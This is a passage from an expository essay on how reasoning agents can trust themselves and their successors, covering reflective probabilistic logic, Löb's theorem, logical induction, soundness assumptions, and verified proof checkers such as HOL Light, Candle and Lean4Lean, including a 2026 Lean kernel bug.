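The sentence W, "my probability is below 0.3", shows why there has to be a margin. T proves that W is equivalent to "Pr(W) < 0.3".

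- If Pr(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of W. Pr(W) would be 1.
- If Pr(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that W is false. Pr(W) would be 0.
- So Pr(W) is exactly 0.3. If the agent knew this exactly, it would again be certain that W is false.

With the margin, the third case causes no contradiction. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, describes the agent as assigning a 30% chance to its probability being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being a tiny bit over. The agent is certain that the probability is above 0.2999.

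To prove that such probabilities exist, we start from any coherent assignment P and consider all the coherent assignments that describe P correctly, that is, they give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b" about P. There is always at least one, because we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol Pr as P. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields an assignment that describes itself correctly. The *walkthrough of definability of truth* sketches the details. The proof gives no method for computing the probabilities.

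### What happens to Löb's theorem

For every sentence φ, this agent is certain of "if Pr(φ) = 1, then φ". If Pr(φ) is 1, the agent is certain of φ. If Pr(φ) is below 1, the agent is certain that it is below 1, and so is certain that the "if" part is false. By contrast, a consistent theory proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

Löb's proof fails here because necessitation does not carry over to certainty. Let G be the sentence "Pr(G) is below 1". If Pr(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make Pr(G) equal to 1. So Pr(G) is 1, and the agent is certain of G while also being certain that Pr(G) is below 1.

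Suppose the agent is also certain that every theorem of T has probability 1. By the same two cases, it is certain of "if Prov_T(φ), then φ" for every φ, which is all of local reflection for T. But this doesn't help Weaver's machine much. A coherent agent gives every theorem of T probability 1 from the start, so it never needs an assistant to find proofs. No computer can be such an agent. If a program could compute coherent probabilities for PA to any desired accuracy, it could separate the sentences PA proves from those PA refutes, which no program can do.

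*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes reflective probabilities that a computer could calculate if it had the answers to the halting problem, which is as close to computable as such probabilities can get. The program that computes them first searches for a proof in T that it will not behave in some particular way, and if it finds one, it behaves in that way. A consistent T therefore cannot rule out any finite pattern of behaviour. This makes the fixed-point argument work, but it also means that a parent reasoning in T could prove hardly anything about a successor that used these probabilities. A reply to the post argues that this is less of a problem, because an agent without false certainties about itself could learn about its own probabilities by observing them.

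### Where the old problem returns

The agent obeys the reflection principle but cannot believe that it does. Let R be the statement that the agent's probabilities are coherent and obey the principle for all φ, a and b.

1. The argument that Pr(G) = 1 uses only coherence and reflection, so T proves that if R is true, then Pr(G) = 1.
2. G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, so T proves that if R is true, G is false.
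3. The agent is certain of G, so it gives R probability 0.

This is worse than the position of a consistent theory, which cannot prove its own consistency but need not refute it. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the result and explains why it matters. The hope was that an agent could start with a small probability for R and come to trust itself by repeatedly conditioning on R, but an agent cannot condition on a statement with probability 0. Commenters discussed a weaker version of R with a small fixed error but did not settle whether it would help.

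G also leads to a counterpart of ω-inconsistency. Since Pr(G) is 1, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is above 1/2, above 2/3, above 3/4 and so on. It is also certain that Pr(G) is below 1, and hence that one of these lower bounds fails. In any model where all these beliefs are true, Pr(G) is below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, so the model contains nonstandard numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which credits the result to Fallenstein, concludes that every coherent reflective agent gives the standard model probability zero.

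The post traces this to countable additivity, the rule that the weights of infinitely many separate sets of models add up to the weight of their union. Without the rule, we can spread all the weight over standard models. But doing so doesn't change the probability of any sentence, so the agent's beliefs stay the same.

Removing the self-reference would not be enough to make an agent interpret "every n" as every ordinary number. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probabilities that do interpret it this way. Such probabilities are 1 for true sentences of arithmetic and 0 for false ones. If an arithmetical formula could define them, "has probability above 1/2" would define arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. So they can't be computed even with the answers to the halting problem, because arithmetical formulas can define anything computed that way.

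### The button again

Suppose an infinite sequence of agents all use the same reflective probabilities, and agent i presses the button unless agent i is certain that a later agent will. As in the procrastination theorem, let L(i) be the statement that some agent after agent i presses the button.

1. Suppose Pr(L(i+1)) is below 1. By reflection, it is certain that it is below 1, so it is certain that agent i + 1 presses the button. So Pr(L(i)) is 1.
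2. Suppose Pr(L(i+1)) is 1. Then Pr(L(i)) is 1 as well, because L(i+1) implies L(i).

Every agent is therefore certain that a later one will press the button, and nobody presses it. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions Fallenstein's report on this, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic". The agents here do not have to weaken their theory at each hand-over, but they end up with the same false belief as the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain. The later agent they expect exists only among the nonstandard numbers to which they assign all their probability.

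Accepting less than certainty does not help. If each agent waits whenever Pr(L(i)) is at least 0.99, the same two cases show that Pr(L(i)) is at least 0.99 for every i. If it is above 0.99 for every i, then every agent is certain that each particular agent will not press the button, yet assigns a probability of more than 99% to the claim that some agent will.

Reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic, have a similar weakness. A reflective oracle is asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, so a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts causes no contradiction.

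Let B_i be a program that outputs 1 if agent i or any later agent presses the button. Checking every later agent would take forever, so B_i checks agent i and consults the oracle about B_(i+1). Agent i has to press the button if B_(i+1) outputs 1 with probability below 1, and otherwise it may wait. Suppose B_i outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does B_(i+1), because B_i outputs 1 whenever B_(i+1) does. Agent i therefore has to press the button, so B_i outputs 1 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption.

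So every B_i outputs 1, and all the agents may wait. Each output is right if the next one is, but the sequence never reaches an agent who presses the button. This endless deferral has the same role as nonstandard numbers in Christiano's logic.

One proposed repair is to require that very late actions make almost no difference to utility. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and its value halves with each step of waiting, then waiting is worth at most 1/2, so the agent presses at once. But this changes the goal, and an agent that doesn't mind when the button gets pressed still has the problem.

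### Learning to trust

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that a computer can run, though very inefficiently. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences, while a theorem prover gradually lists the theorems of T. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. The prices must be set so that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

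This condition lets an agent learn to trust a helper. Suppose a helper quickly writes down one theorem of T each day, but the proofs grow so long that the prover confirms the nth theorem only long after day n. The price of the nth theorem on day n still tends to 1. If it kept dropping well below 1, a trader could keep buying at the low price and profiting once the proofs arrived. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

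However, this trust does not replace an assumption about T, because the helper's claims count as correct when T proves them. For example, an inductor that uses PA + "PA is inconsistent" becomes ever more confident that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt. As n grows, it also becomes ever more confident on day n that the search will not halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. Learning everything that anyone could check about the search therefore does not stop it from expecting the search to halt.

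Löb's theorem also limits these probabilities. A sentence's probability tends to 1 only if T proves the sentence, and by Löb's theorem T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ" only if T proves φ. The probability of that conditional therefore tends to 1 only if T proves φ.

The inductor does gain trust in its own later prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) first proves that today's price is approximately the price the inductor expects later. This is not enough for trust. An agent that gives φ probability 0.5 could expect to learn whether φ is true and then believe the opposite, and its expected later probability would still be 0.5.

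A better condition is that if the agent learns that its later probability for φ will be above p, its present probability for φ becomes at least p. But this fails for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below p". Once the agent learns that the probability will be above p, it knows that the sentence is false. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp limit at p with a gradual one. Let w be 0 if the later price of φ is at most p and 1 if it is at least p + δ, and let w rise in a straight line in between. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that vanishes as the days go on:

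expected value of w × [φ] ≥ p × expected value of w.

For example, with p = 0.9, the inductor expects sentences whose later price is clearly above 0.9 to be true at least 90% of the time. The sentence φ can change from day to day, as long as a program can write down the sentences quickly. The later day can be any number of days ahead, as long as that number is reasonably easy to compute.

This trust follows from the condition about traders, so it needs no separate assumption. But it holds only in the long run. The theorem gives no useful limit on the error at any particular hand-over, and errors that shrink toward zero can still add up. If the nth successor has an independent 1/n chance of going wrong, starting with n = 2, the chance that every successor through n = 1,000 goes right is 1 in 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their inductor does not make decisions. A chain of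 successors needs a theory of action as well as a theory of belief.

### Agents that do not want to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of action. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, and the two may be the same agent at different times. According to them, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would approve its successors. Their paper sketches such results.

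The agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses actions by their expected utility under the beliefs the agent held before observing anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, which fixes its response to every possible observation. It then has no reason to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. The paper describes this as unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its responses is not trusting anyone.

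In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately, after each observation. Suppose that after observation o it considers a self-modifying action that would force its later self to respond to observation o′ with action a′.

1. Forcing a′ is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly while the later self takes a′ of its own accord.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for o and one for o′.
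3. **The agent expects at least as much if it knows only that its later self will take the action that belongs to the best pair.**
4. The agent is certain that this action is also the one with the highest expected utility when it considers o′ by itself.
5. The agent is certain that its later self will take the action with the highest expected utility anyway.
6. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one.

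Line 1 assumes a fair world, line 4 rules out coordination problems between the two choices, and line 5 is the agent's knowledge of its own decision procedure. Line 3, which the paper calls "Faith in Joint Argmax", is the counterpart of soundness. This agent has to assume that whichever action its later calculation picks will be as good as the best one, instead of trusting its successor's proofs.

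The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent does not have to predict its later action, but it has to estimate the action's value as well as if it could. Löb's theorem does not block this kind of trust, but the trust is largely assumed. The agent trusts its own estimate of utility, which can be wrong if its original beliefs are wrong.

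The result also covers only modifications that change one response and cannot force further modifications. The authors expect that they can relax this restriction considerably but not remove it, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's logic could provide these, but no computer can run it. Logical induction is the natural alternative, but the paper gives two reasons why it has not yet produced a theorem of this kind. First, updateless agents rely on their original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Second, if an observation now includes everything the agent believes, the sentence describing it is much longer than any the agent has priced so far.

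Martín Soto and Demski had already added conditions that make an updateless agent possible in this setting, but by the authors' own account the agent was not very good, and the work produced no theorem about trust. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" handles the long sentences by imposing extra coherence rules on them. The authors conjecture that further such conditions would be enough.

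### Estimates that remain open to revision

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a different kind of reasoner, a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a statement and any number of informal arguments about it, and outputs a best guess at the statement's probability. If nothing suggests that two events are related, it treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

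For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, also with probability 1. This is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. The estimator should drop its prediction when given this fact.

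Such an estimator might be able to trust itself where a proof system cannot, because it can revise even an estimate of 1, which does not commit it to the statement as a theorem would. This has not been proved, because there is no estimator yet to prove it about. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments and respecting proofs, and they knew of none that had all six. They also expect that even a good estimator's estimate will sometimes get worse when it is given another valid argument. A parent therefore could not assume that a successor with more arguments is closer to the truth on every question.

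## Testing a soundness assumption and building it into a prover

Even a logical inductor, which can act without a proof, comes to believe whatever T proves. So designers need evidence about T whichever kind of agent they build, and the evidence available depends on which soundness assumption they make.

### What a failure would look like

Suppose a computer goes through all the proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. An optimistic agent reasons in PA + "ZFC is consistent", and a pessimistic agent reasons in PA + "ZFC is inconsistent".

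If the optimist is wrong, the computer eventually halts with a contradiction that PA can check, so the optimist's theory becomes visibly inconsistent. If the pessimist is wrong, the computer never halts, but another day without a result doesn't count against the pessimist's expectation that it will halt one day.

The pessimist could look for a proof that the computer halts by some deadline. If its theory proved that the computer halts within a trillion steps, the pessimist could check by running it for a trillion steps. But a consistent theory never proves a false claim of this kind, so if the computer never halts, the pessimist will not find a deadline. Failing to find a usable deadline is not suspicious either, because a computation can halt too late for anyone to observe. The Goodstein sequence from 4 reaches 0, but only after more steps than anyone could wait for.

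| Assumption | What a failure consists of | What a finite search can find |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | a proof of 0 = 1 | the whole failure |
| Σ1-soundness | a proof that a program halts, when it never does | the proof, but not that the program runs for ever |
| Σ2-soundness | a proof that a program stays stable from some time on, when it never settles | the proof and many upsets, but not that there will always be more |
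| ω-consistency | a proof that some number fails φ, and proofs of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on | the proof about "some number" and finitely many of the others |

A proof in another theory can sometimes show that a program never halts, which waiting cannot do. If a consistent theory U proves that a program never halts, then it never halts, because "this program never halts" is a Π1 sentence. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so if ZFC is consistent, PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves something false. But if T proves that the program halts, the agent has to trust U more than T to accept U's proof. An agent that reasons in T will conclude instead that U is inconsistent.

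### The grounds people have

To believe a proof in U that T is consistent, we need to assume only that U is consistent. The claim that T is Σ1-sound is a Π2 sentence, so to believe a proof of it in U, we need to assume that U is Σ1-sound. In both cases we assume about U what we wanted to know about T. Such a proof won't persuade anyone who doubts both theories, but it helps someone who finds U easier to understand.

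Many mathematicians who read proofs in Lean are in that position. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. It uses a type theory, in which a proposition is a type and its proofs are the members of that type. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had already shown that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if this set theory is. But the conjecture is Π2 (for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes), so consistency is not enough. ZFC is likewise consistent if and only if ZFC + "ZFC is inconsistent" is, yet a proof in the latter would hardly convince anyone.

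Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove the stronger result that Lean's theory and the set theory have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which covers statements about numbers and sets of numbers. If the twin prime conjecture is provable in Lean, it is also provable in the set theory, so the mathematician can accept it without any separate belief about type theory.

The proof depends on what "number" means, because Lean can construct a model of ZFC + "ZFC is inconsistent" whose "numbers" include a code for a contradiction that does not exist. Bresolin and Mamino show that the numbers in Werner's model of set theory match Lean's own, and they have checked this half of the argument in Lean.

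Set theory can also be proved consistent in type theory. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) does this for ZF, using a type theory with the law of excluded middle but without choice. Two consistent theories cannot prove each other's consistency, so at least one of the proofs must use a stronger version of its theory than the version the other proof shows to be consistent.

Someone who believes that the axioms of PA are true of their intended model, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, can conclude that all its theorems are true there, which is much stronger than consistency. This assumes that "and so on" describes a definite structure, and that induction holds there for every property PA can express. The same argument for ZFC with inaccessible cardinals assumes a far larger structure.

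Long use of a theory is good evidence only against failures that people would have noticed. Mathematicians have worked in ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which suggests that it has no short one. This is little evidence that ZFC is Σ1-sound, because PA + "PA is inconsistent" is not Σ1-sound, yet nobody would ever find a contradiction in it. We can also run programs that T proves to halt and see whether they do, but this checks only theorems about programs that halt quickly.

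A proof assistant can help identify which assumptions an argument really uses. Lawrence Paulson's machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem assumed soundness in the standard model. Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, removed that assumption, so their version applies to consistent theories whether or not they are sound. They also worked out how much extra arithmetic Rosser's proof needs because it assumes only consistency instead of ω-consistency.

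### From "accepted" to "true"

An agent that relies on a proof checker learns only that a program accepted φ. To conclude that T proves φ, it must assume that the checker implements T correctly. To conclude φ itself, it must also assume that φ is true if T proves it.

The claim that a checker accepts only proofs in T is Π1, so a single wrongly accepted text refutes it. The claim does not imply that T's theorems are true, and Gödel's second theorem does not stop T from proving it. Designers have to go beyond T only to prove that T itself is consistent or sound.

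HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which allows quantifiers over functions and properties as well as individuals. Only a small kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, can create theorems. Harrison notes in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) that earlier HOL systems had errors in both the logic and the code. One version of the logic allowed unsound definitions of constants, and some programs failed to rename variables when they should have.

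HOL Light cannot prove the consistency of its own logic, unless that logic is inconsistent. Harrison used it to prove two nearby results:

- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs build a model large enough to contain every type. Without the axiom of infinity, every basic type can be finite, and so can every function type built from them. All of these fit inside one infinite set, and full HOL has such a set. With the axiom of infinity, the model must contain the natural numbers, the set of all sets of them, the set of all sets of those, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough for all of these, so the extra axiom asserts that one exists. ZF already proves this, so the extra axiom is modest by the standards of set theory. Apart from the choice of model, the two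 proofs are almost identical.

Harrison thinks a bug in HOL Light is unlikely to have produced a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs, because a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would have to show up in exactly this proof. Another system, Isabelle/HOL, can also check HOL Light's proofs and probably does not have the same bugs.

Harrison proves more about the logic than about the program. The verified model follows the OCaml functions closely, including the complicated one that renames variables, but it omits the rules for defining new constants and types. It also leaves out features of OCaml itself. For example, OCaml's strings could be changed after creation, which weakened the kernel's protection of its data.

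### Getting from a proof to its conclusion

Harrison's theorems conclude that HOL is consistent, but an agent that has learned Prov(φ) wants to infer φ, which requires the conditional Prov(φ) → φ. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, built a tool that proves this conditional in HOL4, another proof assistant for the same logic.

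They distinguish inner HOL, which is a formal description of the logic, from outer HOL, in which they reason about it. Let Safe(t, v) be any condition on two numbers. The tool proves in outer HOL:

if a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals exists, then for every v, if inner HOL proves "for every t, Safe(t, v)", then for every t, Safe(t, v).

This is uniform reflection, the form that a parent needs for its successor. The proof uses an earlier soundness theorem, which shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. The tool then builds a model in which each symbol of the formula has the same meaning as in outer HOL, and proves that the formula is true in the model if and only if it is true in outer HOL. This works even for a false formula, because the resulting conditional is still true.

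The theorem assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists, which ZFC cannot prove if ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a weaker assumption would be enough to get a model of HOL. They chose one that set theorists have long studied, and MIRI describes this simpler axiom as an advance on Kumar's earlier result, which directly assumed a model of set theory. The tool took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

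One use of this theorem is not enough for an operating system that can replace itself, including the part that approves replacements. Inner HOL lacks the inaccessible cardinal axiom, so the next version could not repeat the argument. Adding the axiom to inner HOL means outer HOL needs two inaccessibles, and so on.

Their solution, model polymorphism, implements the idea behind parametric polymorphism, in which the agent proves safety for an unspecified number of steps. Now let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any versions it allows, behaves safely for t updates. The theorem becomes:

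for every v, if inner HOL proves "for every t, if there are t nested inaccessibles, then Safe(t, v)", then for every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessibles, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose the initial system installs v only if it has the inner proof mentioned here. With t + 1 inaccessibles, every version it installs is safe for t updates, so the initial system is safe for t + 1. The same kind of statement must be proved for its replacements. A replacement can therefore keep the same rule and justify it with the same proof, because the number of updates left and the number of inaccessibles needed decrease together.

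To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, we need t nested inaccessibles for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain a model of this from a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption. They leave an actual self-modifying system for future work. Their theorem concerns HOL's rules of inference, so an operating system that relied on the theorem would still need a separate proof that its checker follows those rules.

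### Replacing or verifying the whole checker

Milawa, a prover that Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis verified down to its machine code, lets users replace its entire proof checker. As Fallenstein and Kumar explain, the user must first prove that every sentence the new checker can prove was already provable with the old one. This avoids the need for stronger axioms, because the new checker is faster and more convenient but proves no new theorems.

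But a rule of this kind needs more than consistency. Suppose a checker for PA + "PA is inconsistent" followed it. That theory proves that every sentence is provable, so the checker would approve a new checker that accepts everything. The requirement that an old proof exists for every new one is Π2, and we need Σ1-soundness to trust a proof of it. If the user instead had to prove a definite limit, for example that the old proof is at most a thousand times as long as the new one, the requirement would be Π1 and consistency would be enough.

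Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, fills the gap that Harrison left between the model and the running program. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's correctness theorem covers the machine code and guarantees that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. *Candle* (2025), the journal article on the system, describes an interactive prover that runs its own compiler while people use it. This is about as much as anyone could ask of the implementation, but the guarantee still depends on a model of higher-order logic, and Gödel's theorem means that this requires assuming more than that logic can prove.

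### Lean in 2026

Nobody has a comparable theorem for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean. The checker is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel but can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The project also aims to verify the checker in Lean, since Lean can prove things about programs.

Carneiro had shown that Lean is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n. That proof no longer applies directly, because Lean 4, the current version, added features that change the theory. The talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) confirms that Lean has an intended interpretation in set theory but that nobody has formalised the proof of soundness.

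Carneiro found a mistake in the earlier work's proof that an expression has essentially only one type, and in 2024 listed the result as a conjecture. The soundness of the logic doesn't depend on that result, because there are other ways to build the model, but the proof that the checker is correct needs some form of it.

The two claims are not completely independent, though. Carneiro expects that Lean cannot prove that a checker for Lean always finishes, because such proofs tend to require assumptions as strong as the soundness of the logic. Some expressions make the natural checking procedure loop forever. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough for checking Mathlib.

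The 2026 version of the paper reports proofs of correctness for parts of the kernel, and Carneiro found one soundness bug while working on these proofs. The largest gap concerns inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to construct their members. Lean4Lean can process these definitions, but the theory does not yet specify exactly what a valid definition adds.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a certain simple process reaches 1 from every starting number. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted on skybrian-links, the kernel had failed to check some parameters of nested inductive types. The postmortem calls the bug an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

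The disproof had the form "some n such that every m", so nobody could have refuted it by computing Collatz sequences. But the bug made any statement provable, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Six days before, they had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's note on *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*.

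Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in it. Lean4Lean would not have caught the problem either, because it had copied its treatment of inductive types from the kernel, including the kernel's bug. The developers still recommend independent checkers, and they promise in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) to invest in more of them.

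According to Lean's page of test results, Lean4Lean is not really independent for this reason. In the November 2026 results, Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid test cases and accepted 143 of the 150 valid ones. The seven wrong rejections could cause an agent that acts only on accepted proofs to miss an opportunity, but not to form a false belief.
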